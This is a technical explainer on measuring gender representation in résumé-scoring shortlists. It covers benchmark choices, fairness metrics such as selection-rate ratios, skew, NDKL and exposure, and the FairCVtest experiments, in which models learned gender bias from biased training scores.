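# Measuring gender representation in the shortlists that résumé-scoring models produce

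## What is a top-k shortlist, and what can it be balanced against?

A résumé-scoring model is a computer program that gives each applicant's résumé a numerical score. Employers and recruitment agencies use these scores to rank candidates for a job. Recruiters rarely read the whole ranking. They start with the highest scorers, often the top 100, and this group is the top-k shortlist, where k is the length of the list. To measure gender representation in a shortlist, an auditor counts the women and men on it and compares the counts with a standard for what they should be. Counting is usually easier than choosing the standard, because several are in use, people defend them for different reasons, and the same list can meet one but not another.

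### From résumé to shortlist

Employers use scoring because they have so many résumés to review. The average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hiring software. Agencies that search for candidates themselves face far larger numbers. For example, Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, holds over 180,000 CVs.

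Peña, Fierrez and colleagues describe a typical model in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025). Each résumé consists of a short written biography and seven numbers that describe education, experience, availability, languages and recommendations. A language model converts the biography into 768 numbers, and a second network combines these with the original seven to produce a score between 0 and 1. The developers train the system on résumés that already have scores, generally from human assessors, until its outputs are close to those scores. In the workflow that *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) simulates, each résumé instead receives a score from 1 to 100 against the job description, independently of the other candidates.

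The software then sorts the scores from high to low and keeps the top k, which turns numerical predictions into yes-or-no decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe the usual way to do this, which is to choose a threshold and give a yes to everyone who scores above it. A shortlist also has a threshold, but it is the score of the candidate in place k rather than a number fixed beforehand, so an applicant's result depends on who else applied. A score of 0.71 may rank 60th in one pool and 160th in another.

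The cut also changes which differences in score matter. With k at 100, a gap of 0.001 between the 100th and 101st candidates puts one on the list and leaves the other off, while a gap of 0.2 between the first and the 50th has no effect on who is on the list. If scores are whole numbers, several candidates may tie at the cut, and another rule, such as order of application, is needed to choose between them.

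Candidates below the cut may never reach a human reader. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex view an average of about 106 CVs per job and contact about 23 people. These recruiters can also find candidates by searching the database by hand, but many employers can't. In earlier interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), an HR manager described starting at the top of the list and stopping after finding 30 qualified people. The manager accepted that page two might have just as many, who "won't get the offer because they're not in the top". A recruiter admitted to losing concentration at around the twentieth CV.

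A candidate's rank within the shortlist therefore matters, as well as whether they make the list. For this reason, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that fairness definitions built for yes-or-no decisions fit rankings imperfectly. These definitions are still the natural starting point when the recruiter reads the whole shortlist and nothing beyond it.

### One list, four benchmarks

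The pool is the full set of applicants or profiles that the model scores for one job or one search. A group's selection rate is the number of its members on the shortlist divided by the number in the pool. The benchmark share is the share of women that an auditor compares the shortlist against. Someone has to choose this share, which Fabris and colleagues call the "desired representation" of a group in their formulas.

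In an invented example, a job has 1,000 applicants, 300 women and 700 men. The employer would consider 250 of them qualified, 100 women and 150 men. Nationally, women hold 45% of jobs in the occupation. The model's top 100 contains 40 women and 60 men. The selection rate is 40/300, or 13.3%, for women and 60/700, or 8.6%, for men.

| Benchmark | Benchmark share | Women expected in the top 100 | Verdict on a list with 40 women |
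|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 50% | 50 | 10 too few |
| The occupation in the wider labour market | 45% | 45 | 5 too few |
| The qualified part of the pool | 40% | 40 | Exact match |
| The whole pool | 30% | 30 | 10 too many |

Nothing about the list changes from row to row, yet it goes from short of women to over-supplied with them.

Few people in hiring seem to want equal numbers of women and men as a general rule. Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 job seekers, recruiters, agency staff and company representatives, and one job seeker backed equal quotas outright. An HR partner at an educational institution thought them necessary in some fields, because they make an organisation notice its own bias. An equal split is the benchmark for someone who regards the make-up of the pool as part of the problem. It disadvantages the larger group. In the invented example, a list of 50 qualified women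 and 50 qualified men would include half of the qualified women but only a third of the qualified men. A job seeker in the interviews made a related objection, that a strict quota can push out attributes more important for the job.

Comparing the shortlist with the whole pool appeals to people who want a check that requires no judgement of merit. One recruiter reasoned that if the pool is evenly split and 18 of the 20 people on the list are women, something has gone wrong. This check can mislead because a job advertisement may attract many unsuitable men or many unsuitable women. In a searchable database, it is also unclear who belongs to the pool. Almost none of the 180,000 people in the Jobindex database are candidates for any given vacancy, so Kaya and Bogers distinguish the set of all CVs from the subset that qualifies for the job.

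That qualified subset had the widest support in the interviews. Participants argued that if five of 25 qualified candidates are women, a recruiter should expect to contact one woman for every four men. Employers have reason to agree, because they can meet this standard without shortlisting anyone unqualified if enough people qualify to fill the list. They may still have to pass over a stronger qualified candidate for a weaker one if the top scorers include a smaller share of women than the whole qualified group. Kaya and Bogers also caution that qualifications may reflect earlier unfairness. Where men have long dominated a field, women's experience and education may look different on paper, so fewer women would meet a benchmark based on the usual credentials.

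Several interviewees cited the wider labour market to explain why a lopsided shortlist need not be suspicious, since most nurses are women and most IT workers are men. An auditor might instead compare the applicant pool with the labour market to check whether it was skewed before scoring began. Fabris and colleagues describe how advertising systems can show a vacancy mostly to one gender, and how wording such as "leadership" can make a post less attractive to women. A shortlist with the same gender mix as the resulting pool would preserve these effects. The occupation's gender mix is not a neutral benchmark either, because it reflects past hiring.

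The choice of benchmark already arises in industry. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring dashboard with a large European job platform. In their illustration, women make up 39.39% of the candidates for one vacancy, which is below the platform's average of 43.30% but above the 35.09% typical of comparable job titles. These figures describe the candidate pool rather than the shortlist, but the same difficulty applies to both.

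Part of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about what a résumé measures. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) contrasts two of them. Under "what you see is what you get", the data on paper are a good guide to ability, so a gap between groups on paper is a real gap. Someone who believes this has reason to balance the shortlist against the qualified part of the pool. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the ability that matters, so a gap on paper must come from how the data measure people. This belief favours balancing against the whole pool.

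Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, find this contrast too coarse. They distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed, and the record on the CV. Suppose women's résumés show less experience on average. The résumés may understate what the women can do, which is a measurement error, or they may be accurate because the women had fewer chances to gain experience. A pool benchmark corrects a mistake about present ability in the first case and compensates for unequal earlier chances in the second. An employer could accept one aim and reject the other. Hertweck and colleagues also use two counterexamples to argue that knowing a gap has an unjust origin does not settle whether selection rates should be equal. An auditor cannot resolve that dispute with a statistic computed from the shortlist, and so has to state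 the benchmark and the reason for it.

### Statistical parity and equality of opportunity

Two of the benchmarks correspond to formal definitions that recur throughout the research. Statistical parity is the condition that women and men have the same selection rate:

P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man)

The vertical bar means "given that the applicant is". In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) state the condition in terms of composition, so that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographics as the underlying population. For a shortlist, the two versions are equivalent. If both groups have the same selection rate, that rate is k divided by the pool size, and women's share of the list equals their share of the pool. In the invented example, the common rate would be 100/1,000, or 10%, which gives 30 women and 70 men.

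Equality of opportunity applies the same comparison to qualified people only:

P(shortlisted | woman, qualified) = P(shortlisted | man, qualified)

Hardt and colleagues proposed it in response to two objections to statistical parity, both of which they credit to Dwork and colleagues. Under parity, an employer can choose carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Parity can also rule out a perfect selection, because a model that picked exactly the qualified people would violate parity if a larger proportion of one group were qualified.

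If all 100 people on the list in the example are qualified, it includes 40 of the 100 qualified women and 60 of the 150 qualified men, which is 40% of each group. Equality of opportunity then holds, but statistical parity fails. If ten of the 40 women are instead unqualified, the list still has 40 women and still matches the qualified benchmark in the table, but a qualified woman's chance of being on it drops to 30%, while a qualified man's stays at 40%. Matching the benchmark share is therefore a weaker condition than equality of opportunity, and telling the two apart requires checking whether the individuals on the list are qualified.

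Statistical parity is practical to measure because it requires only the shortlist and the gender of everyone in the pool. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the labels that mark people as suitable are untrustworthy, but warns that it is misleading when the groups' true rates of suitability differ. An auditor who distrusts the labels will struggle to tell whether those rates differ.

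Measuring equality of opportunity requires labelling every applicant as qualified or unqualified, including those below the cut, whose résumés perhaps no one has read. He and colleagues judge manual labelling infeasible on a large platform, and they note that using an algorithm's matching score as a proxy for qualification may build bias into the definition itself. Suppose a scoring model classifies all 150 qualified men as qualified but only 75 of the 100 qualified women, and its shortlist contains 33 of those 75 women and 67 of the men. The shortlisting rates look fair when calculated from the model's classifications, at 44% for women and 45% for men, but the true rates among qualified applicants are 33% and 45%.

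Hiring records contain other labels, such as an interview, an offer or a later performance rating. Each comes from a human decision that may favour one gender, and performance ratings exist only for people who got the job. Fabris and colleagues urge caution about treating such variables as ground truth.

### What the data record about gender

All of these shares and rates divide applicants into women and men, and most research data include only those two categories. Fabris and colleagues catalogue 20 hiring datasets and mark only one, a set of student video interviews, as including a non-binary option. Peña and colleagues, whose data code men as 0 and women as 1, acknowledge this limitation and call for more inclusive definitions. A binary dataset either omits non-binary applicants or places them in a group to which they do not belong. A third category would help, but in a single pool it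 might contain too few people for a meaningful selection rate.

Many datasets also lack self-reported gender, so researchers or their software infer it from first names, pronouns or photographs. Errors in these inferences carry over into every count. Of the CVs that Kaya and Bogers studied, about 41% had a self-reported gender, 36% had an inferred one, and for 23% it was unknown.

Gaps of that size can create uncertainty larger than the differences between benchmarks. Suppose a top 100 contains 31 known women, 46 known men and 23 people of unrecorded gender. Women make up 40% of the candidates whose gender is known, but their share of the whole shortlist could be anywhere from 31% to 54%, even if everyone in the unrecorded group is either a woman or a man. He and colleagues suggest reporting such a range when people's willingness to disclose an attribute may depend on the attribute itself,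 but concede that the range may be too wide to act on.

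## Which numbers describe the gender make-up of a shortlist?

Fabris and colleagues list 21 measures of fairness in hiring, and other researchers have added more. The most common measures for shortlists need only four counts: the numbers of women and men on the list and in the pool. These measures can still lead to opposite conclusions about the same list, because they combine the counts in different ways and some include a benchmark in the formula.

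Suppose a model scores 4,800 applicants, of whom 1,440 (30%) are women and 3,360 are men. The top 100 form the shortlist, which contains 25 women and 75 men. The benchmark is women's 30% share of the pool. In the formulas below, w and m are the numbers of women and men on the shortlist, and W and M are the numbers of women and men in the pool.

### Shares and selection rates

The simplest measure is women's share of the list, w/k, which is 25%. Subtracting the benchmark gives a gap of −5 percentage points, or five fewer women than a proportional list would contain. Outside auditors often have only the share, because they can't observe the pool. Fabris and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where a campaigner learns who saw an advert but not who could have seen it.

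A gap in percentage points is easy to understand, but the same gap matters more when the benchmark is lower. Five points below a benchmark of 30% leaves women with five-sixths of the places they would have on a proportional list, while five points below a benchmark of 10% leaves them with half.

Selection rates take account of group size. The rate is 25/1,440, or 1.74%, for women and 75/3,360, or 2.23%, for men, a difference of half a percentage point. The difference can never be large here, because a list of 100 from 4,800 applicants selects only about 2% of them. Even a list with no women would produce a difference of just 3 points. Fabris and colleagues warn that differences fail to capture large disparities when selection rates are small, as they always are for a short list from a large pool.

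Dividing one rate by the other avoids it. The selection-rate ratio is 1.74/2.23, or 0.78, and it would be zero for a list with no women. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidance, sets a minimum for this ratio:

min(w/W, m/M) / max(w/W, m/M) ≥ 0.8

The example narrowly fails. With 26 women the ratio would be 0.82, and any list with 26 to 34 women passes. One candidate can therefore change the result, whether or not the difference is larger than chance would produce.

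Putting the smaller rate on top also hides which group has the lower rate. A list with 36 women gives 0.76 and a list with 25 gives 0.78, although the lower rate is men's in the first list and women's in the second. Fabris and colleagues therefore consider the ratio easy to interpret only if the auditor also reports which group did worst. Kaya and Bogers avoid the ambiguity by always putting the protected group's rate on top, so a value below 1 means that group is under-represented and a value above 1 means it is over-represented.

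Kaya and Bogers also calculate the ratio among qualified candidates only, which they call conditional demographic parity. A value of 1 means that equality of opportunity holds.

### The ratio inside the list

Some researchers divide the number of women on the list by the number of men on it. In the example this gives 25/75, or 0.33, which is far below the selection-rate ratio of 0.78. A simple equation connects the two:

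(w/W) / (m/M) = (w/m) × (M/W)

The last term is the number of men in the pool for each woman, here 2.33. The two ratios are equal only when this term is 1, which means women make up half of the pool. The table shows how much the ratios can differ when women make up 30% of the pool.

| Women in the top 100 | Smaller gender divided by larger, inside the list | Selection-rate ratio | Gender with the lower selection rate |
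|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.78 | Women |
| 30 | 0.43 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | Men |

On the ratio inside the list, a list that matches the pool scores 0.43 and an evenly split list scores a perfect 1. On the selection-rate ratio, the list that matches the pool scores 1 and the evenly split list scores 0.43.

The confusion comes from studies that test on equal numbers of women and men, where the make-up of a shortlist does show whether statistical parity holds. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) defines P% as the ratio of women to men in the top 100, or of men to women if that is smaller, and describes it as a measure of demographic parity, another name for statistical parity. That description is accurate for its test data, 4,800 synthetic profiles split equally between women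 and men. Peña and colleagues also read parity from the make-up of the list, and rely on the same balance. The profiles come from FairCVdb, a research dataset whose test portion is "almost perfectly balanced" by gender, according to *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023).

Few real applicant pools are balanced like this. If an employer applied the formula to the example's pool and required a value of at least 0.8, the top 100 would need to include 45 women, and women's selection rate would be almost twice men's. Someone who wants an evenly split list can still use the ratio inside the list, but should say that the benchmark is 50% and not call the result statistical parity.

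### Skew and KL divergence

Skew at k compares the list with any benchmark the auditor chooses. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced it at LinkedIn, where they used it to monitor searches for job candidates. The formula for one group is:

skew at k = ln(share of the top k / benchmark share)

For women in the example, this is ln(0.25/0.30), or −0.18. For men it is ln(0.75/0.70), or +0.07. Zero means the group's share matches the benchmark exactly, and a negative value means it is less than the benchmark share. The logarithm treats over- and under-representation evenly, so twice the benchmark share gives +0.69 and half of it gives −0.69. It also makes the size of the number harder to interpret, because a reader has to raise e to the power of the skew to recover the plain ratio. For women that ratio is 0.83, so they have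 83% of the places that a proportional list would give them.

Readers who compare published skew values should check the definition, because three papers calculate skew differently. Under the original formula, the example's list has a skew of −0.18. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) leaves out the logarithm, which gives 0.83, with 1 as a perfect match. A third version, from He and colleagues, subtracts the pool share from the list share, which gives −0.05. The original paper also mistakenly gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value, instead of −0.69.

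Each group has its own skew, so Geyik and colleagues add two summaries. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group and MaxSkew is the highest. In the example, MinSkew is −0.18 (women) and MaxSkew is +0.07 (men). On their own, the two summaries show how large the worst disadvantage is but not which group has it.

Ghosh and colleagues divide the smallest skew by the largest, using skew without logarithms. This gives 0.83/1.07, or 0.78, the same as the selection-rate ratio. The two ratios are always equal when the benchmark is the pool, because each group's list share divided by its pool share is its selection rate multiplied by N/k, where N is the size of the pool. Skew therefore adds no information about parity with the pool beyond what the selection rates provide, but it also works with other benchmarks, such as women's share of the qualified candidates.

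Skew can't be calculated when a list contains no women, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Geyik and colleagues say the calculation may need an adjustment, but the result then depends on the adjustment. Counting zero women as half a woman gives a skew of −4.1, and as a tenth of a woman, −5.7. Reporting that the list contained no women is clearer than reporting an adjusted skew.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines the groups into one number. It is the average of their skews, weighted by their shares of the list:

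KL = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.70) ≈ 0.006

KL divergence is zero for an exact match and positive for any other list. It does not show which gender is over-represented, since a top 100 with 35 women also gives 0.006. Its size has no everyday meaning, and its maximum depends on which gender is missing. In the example, a list of 100 men has a divergence of 0.36 and a list of 100 women has 1.20.

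Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys use KL divergence differently, to compare the distribution of scores among all women in the pool with the distribution among all men. Papers call both calculations just "KL", but this one describes the whole pool and does not directly show who is in the top 100.

### When the order of the list matters

The measures so far don't take ranking into account. They give the same result whether the 25 women hold the first 25 places or the last 25. This is reasonable if a recruiter reads all 100 résumés with equal care. Otherwise, an auditor needs a measure that gives more weight to higher places.

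A common weight for each place is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.29 for tenth and 0.15 for hundredth. Women's share of attention, which He and colleagues call group exposure, is the total weight of the places women hold divided by the total for the whole list. Another version divides each gender's total weight by the number of people of that gender in the pool, then compares the two averages. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues call the result the exposure ratio in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2023).

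Two further measures use the same weights. The discounted representation difference (DRD) is the total weight of women's places minus the total weight of everyone else's. Normalised discounted cumulative KL divergence (NDKL), which Geyik and colleagues proposed alongside skew, repeats the divergence calculation for the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and takes a weighted average:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ KL(top i, benchmark) / log₂(i + 1)

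The sum runs over every list length i, and Z is the sum of the weights. Shorter lists get more weight, so an imbalance near the top raises NDKL the most.

The table shows these measures for three orderings of the same 25 women and 75 men, on the assumption that nobody below place 100 gets any attention.

| Measure | Women in places 1–25 | Women in every fourth place | Women in places 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
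| Women's share of the list | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Skew at 100 for women | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Women's share of attention | 39% | 24% | 18% |
| Exposure ratio, women to men | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| DRD for women | −4.7 | −11.1 | −13.2 |
| NDKL | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The attention share and the exposure ratio match what most people would expect. Women receive more attention than their 30% share of the pool when they come first and less when they come last.

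NDKL is highest, meaning least fair, when women hold the first 25 places, and much lower when men hold the first 75. This happens because KL divergence is asymmetric. Where women are 30% of the pool, a run of women is further from the benchmark than a run of men, so it adds more to the total. An employer who chose between these two orders by NDKL alone would put the women last. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL does not show which group is treated unfairly, and Fabris and colleagues add that an advantage at one rank cannot make up for a disadvantage at another. NDKL is also above zero for any list with two genders, because the first place must go to one of them. In the evenly spaced list, the first three places, all held by men, account for more than three-quarters of the total.

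DRD has the same problem with unbalanced pools. It reaches zero only if women receive as much attention as everyone else combined, so it is negative in all three arrangements, even when women receive 39% of the attention. In a pool with 30% women, a list that gave them exactly 30% of the attention would have a DRD of about −8.4.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of formula. If a recruiter reads the first 20 résumés and stops, women's share of attention in the three arrangements becomes 100%, 25% and 0%. To set the weights, He and colleagues suggest estimating them from how often recruiters inspect each position. They recommend an unweighted measure when only being on the list matters, and DRD when the ranking also influences later hiring decisions.

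Geyik and colleagues offer a check that needs no attention weights. At each list length, they calculate each group's minimum number of people as its benchmark share times the length, rounded down. They count the lengths at which some group falls short. If only shortfalls of women are counted, the list with women first fails at 14 of 100 lengths, and the list with women last fails at 97. Unlike NDKL, this version shows which order is worse for women.

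### Whether the right people are on the list

A shortlist can have the expected number of women and still leave out women whom accurate scores would have put on it. Recall at k by gender checks for this by comparing the model's list with the list based on accurate scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys take the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores and calculate what fraction of the women and of the men among them also appear in the model's top 100.

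Suppose the truly best 100 candidates in the example are 30 women and 70 men, and the model's list includes 21 of those women and 63 of those men. Recall is then 70% for women and 90% for men, a gap of 20 points. The other four women and 12 men on the list take the places of 16 better candidates, nine of them women.

Overall recall is 84%, which does not show the gap. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* makes the same point about standard measures of ranking quality, which can be high overall even when the model systematically demotes one group.

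Recall by gender is close to equality of opportunity, except that it counts candidates who are "among the truly best 100" rather than those who are "qualified". This cutoff is precise but somewhat arbitrary, since the candidate who is truly 101st does not count. The greater difficulty is that the auditor needs the true scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys have them because the dataset is synthetic, and they note that a real employer generally would not.

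Gao, Ge and Shah (2022), in *FAIR*, combine quality and balance in a single number, which they designed for the variety of topics in web search results. At each rank, their measure divides the usefulness of the result by 1 plus the KL divergence of the list up to that point. It then adds up these values, with less weight for lower ranks, and scales the total so that the best possible value is 1. They developed it partly because they think measures such as NDKL discount divergence in the wrong way. The same imbalance counts for less further down the list, and they conclude that this encourages fairness at lower ranks. This objection is hard to accept, because a smaller penalty further down makes balance near the top more important, which they also want.

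Like NDKL, their measure does not show which gender a list favours. If all 100 candidates in the example are equally useful, it gives 0.73 to the list with women first and 0.77 to the list with women last. Because it is a single score, a low value could also come from either weak candidates or an unbalanced list, so separate figures for recall and composition are more informative in an audit.

### What comparisons of the measures have found

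Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, compared a range of ranking measures on book recommendations for 5,000 readers, with women authors as the protected group, and on three sets of results from academic search engines. The measures often disagreed about which system was fairer, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. Measures based on ratios became extremely large or undefined when one group had few or no results. The researchers also had to drop a relative of NDKL that checks the list only at every tenth place because, among other faults, it rates a list with fewer than ten people of known gender as perfectly fair.

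For a single ranking, they recommend attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), the distance between each group's share of attention and its benchmark share. It works with more than two groups, uncertain group membership and any choice of weights or benchmark.

Schumacher and colleagues viewed it much less favourably. They set out 13 properties that a ranking measure might need and tested 11 measures against them. AWRF and three NDKL-type measures met only one property, that their values stay within fixed limits. None of the four shows which group is at a disadvantage, and moving a woman above an equally good man can make the score worse. The exposure ratio and its relatives show which group is at a disadvantage and respond correctly to such a swap, but most have no upper limit.

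The two verdicts on AWRF can be reconciled, because Raj and Ekstrand valued its flexibility, while Schumacher and colleagues tested a version whose distance formula discards the sign of the difference. An auditor with two groups can subtract the benchmark share from women's share of attention and keep the sign. For the three arrangements in the table, this gives +9, −6 and −12 points, which shows the direction and size of the difference.

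Schumacher and colleagues also found that the range of all but one of the measures changes with the length of the ranking and the proportions of the groups, so a score for a nursing vacancy cannot be compared with one for an engineering vacancy. These measures are least sensitive when one group is a small minority, which may be when discrimination is most likely. Placing all of that group's members last can still produce a score close to perfect fairness. The range of skew also varies, with a maximum for women of 1.2 when their benchmark share is 30% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

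The exception is pairwise statistical parity, whose range is always −1 to 1. Across all possible pairs of one woman and one man, it is the proportion in which the woman ranks higher minus the proportion in which the man does. Because all pairs count equally, wherever they are in the ranking, the measure describes the ranking of the whole pool well but hardly describes the shortlist. The example's pool contains 4.8 million such pairs, and only 1,875 of them lie within the top 100, so moving all 25 women from the top of the shortlist to the bottom would change the measure by less than 0.001.

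*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) warns about using the same measure to design a system and to judge it. The paper re-examines MORAL, a method that ranks suggested connections in a network. MORAL adjusts its rankings to reduce the same divergence that NDKL measures, so NDKL may make it look particularly good. The paper therefore adds AWRF as a check. The choice between the two measures can reverse a conclusion. In the example, the list with women first is the less fair of the two extremes by NDKL (0.56 against 0.31), but the list with women last is less fair by AWRF with the paper's distance formula (0.23 against 0.18).

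Research on these weaknesses is still limited. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis on the limits of fairness measures, identifies only one earlier paper that touches on the problem, by Raj and Ekstrand, although Schumacher and colleagues had done related work by 2023. The theoretical criticism in the thesis mainly concerns fairness between individual items, so it does not settle which group measure to use.

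For a shortlist that recruiters read in full, publishing the four counts is the best starting point. Anyone can then calculate the share, the selection-rate ratio and the skew, or use a different benchmark. Measures of attention are worth adding when there is evidence of how far down the list recruiters read, and recall is useful when there are trustworthy scores to compare with.

Comparing women with men cannot show how opportunities are divided among the women. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes this as a general limit of measures that compare groups. If an agency ran 50 searches on the same database, the same 30 women could fill the women's places every time. Each list would match a 30% benchmark even though the other 1,410 women never appeared.

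## What happens to the top 100 when a model learns from biased scores?

Many résumé-scoring models learn from the scores people gave earlier applicants. If those people marked women down, the model may learn to do the same and shortlist too few women. With real data, an auditor can rarely confirm this, because nobody knows what the scores would have been without the bias. In *Bias in Multimodal AI*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by creating both the applicants and the bias. Their experiment, FairCVtest, combines the FairCVdb dataset, several scoring models and a procedure for comparing the shortlists.

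### How FairCVtest works

FairCVdb contains 24,000 synthetic résumés. In the original version, 12 numbers describe each applicant's merits: education, availability, previous experience, presence of a recommendation letter, and proficiency in eight languages. Each résumé also has a gender, one of three ethnic groups and a photograph of a real face. The researchers based education levels on US census figures without separating women from men, so neither gender has an advantage.

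Each résumé has an unbiased score between 0 and 1, which is a weighted sum of the merits plus a small random amount:

unbiased score = (weight₁ × merit₁) + … + (weight₁₂ × merit₁₂) + noise

The researchers set the weights after consulting a recruitment expert. The noise gives people with identical merits slightly different scores, as human assessors might. Gender does not appear in the formula.

The researchers then created a second set of scores that penalises women. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting gap between a woman and a man with the same merits as 0.2, a fifth of the scale. It describes the gap as a bonus for men rather than a penalty for women, but the ranking is the same either way.

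A small neural network learns to predict one set of scores from 19,200 of the résumés. It then scores the other 4,800, and the 100 highest scorers form the shortlist. Women make up half of the candidates in both the 19,200 and the 4,800.

In an ordinary pool, a top 100 with 23 women could result from bias, a shortage of women applicants or a difference in qualifications. FairCVtest rules out the last two. Half of its pool are women, and so are about half of the best candidates, because merits do not depend on gender and the unbiased scores ignore it. The benchmark is therefore about 50 women, whether it is based on an even split, women's share of the pool or their share of qualified candidates.

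Because the pool is split evenly between the two genders, the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their numbers on the list. Peña and colleagues caution that failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself prove discrimination.

### The 2020 shortlists

The researchers varied the scores used for training and the information that the model received in addition to the merits.

| Training scores | Information besides merits | Men in top 100 | Women in top 100 | Selection-rate ratio |
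|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Gender | 51 | 49 | 0.96 |
| Biased | Gender | 87 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Biased | None | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Biased | Face features | 77 | 23 | 0.30 |
| Biased | Face features with gender information removed | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on unbiased scores had access to gender but produced an almost even list, because gender did not help to predict those scores. With access to the same information, the model trained on biased scores produced a list of 87 men and 13 women. About 3.6% of the men in the pool made the list, compared with 0.5% of the women. The model was functioning correctly, since it had learned to predict the scores in its training data, and those scores penalised women.

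Taking gender away restored the balance, even though the training scores were just as biased. Some arithmetic explains why. For a model that minimises the average squared error, the ideal prediction is:

prediction = score deserved on merit − penalty × P(woman | everything the model sees)

If the biased scores penalize women by 0.2 and the model's inputs include gender, the model subtracts 0.2 from every woman and nothing from any man. If its only inputs are merits, which give no clue to gender in this dataset, each candidate is equally likely to be a woman or a man, so the model subtracts the average penalty of 0.1 from everyone. The ranking is then the same as it would be without the penalty.

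A photograph changes the estimated probability that a candidate is a woman. If photographs indicate that one candidate is 90% likely to be a woman and another 10% likely, the model subtracts 0.18 from the first candidate's score and 0.02 from the second's, so the first needs noticeably better merits to reach the same score. The 2020 networks minimised absolute error instead of squared error, so their ideal prediction moves more abruptly towards the penalised score once a candidate is more likely to be a woman than a man. The penalty still depends on how well the inputs reveal gender.

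### How a model recovers gender it was never given

The face features came from ResNet-50, an image-processing network trained to recognise individual people. It converts a photograph into 2,048 numbers, which an extra layer reduces to 20. The network was not trained to identify gender, but some of the features that distinguish one face from another also differ between women and men.

Merits explain almost everything about the biased scores except the penalty. Any of the 20 numbers that varies with gender helps predict who received the penalty, so the scoring model learns to give it weight. The developers may not notice, because gender is not among the inputs.

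To remove gender from the face features, the researchers used a method from *SensitiveNets* (2019). It involves a separate detector that estimates the probability that a face is a man's. Training then adds a penalty based on this estimate, for which *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* gives the formula:

log(1 + |0.9 − P(man)|)

The penalty is smallest when the detector gives every face a 0.9 probability of being a man's, which means it cannot tell women and men apart. In the method's original tests, the performance of gender and ethnicity detectors fell by 60–80%, while the system's ability to verify a person's identity fell by only 5%. In FairCVtest, the number of men on the shortlist fell from 77 to 50.

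*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* extended the experiment to text in 2023. In its version of FairCVdb, each profile has a name and a short biography from a collection of real online biographies. Each profile also has seven merits instead of 12, plus a rating of how well the person's professional sector suits the job. The paper compares three models that all use merits, a face and a biography, and it takes the top 1,000 from the same number of test profiles as the earlier experiment.

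A model trained on unbiased scores produced a top 100 that was 51.9% men. When a model was trained on biased scores, the list was 72.9% men, and women's selection rate was 37% of men's. A third model was also trained on the biased scores, but its face features no longer revealed gender and its biographies omitted names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Its list was 52.8% men, and women's selection rate was 89% of men's.

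The researchers also trained separate classifiers to predict gender from each scoring model's internal data, using the numbers from the first layer that combines the face, biography and merits. A random guess would be right half the time. The best classifier was right for 65.0% of candidates when the scoring model had learned from unbiased scores, and for 89.5% when it had learned from biased ones. Both models received the same inputs, so the difference came from the scores. Accuracy fell to 54.1% when gender information was removed from the inputs.

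The 65.0% result matters for interpreting other studies of hidden gender cues because that model's internal data revealed some gender information, yet its shortlist was almost even. A cue makes the shortlist lopsided only if the model also learns to use it against one group.

Such cues are common in real résumés. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They matched women with men who had similar skills, degrees and experience, so that a detector could not rely on differences in occupation. They then deleted names, contact details, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. Given a random woman's résumé and a random man's, their best detector could still tell which was which 82% of the time.

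The figure fell further, to 72%, after Parasurama and Sedoc removed the 10,000 words most predictive of gender, and to 54% after they removed 40,000. Once it dropped below about 70%, a model that predicted which applicants would hear back from the employer began to perform worse. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the detector after each round of deletions, so a new one might have found cues that the old one missed.

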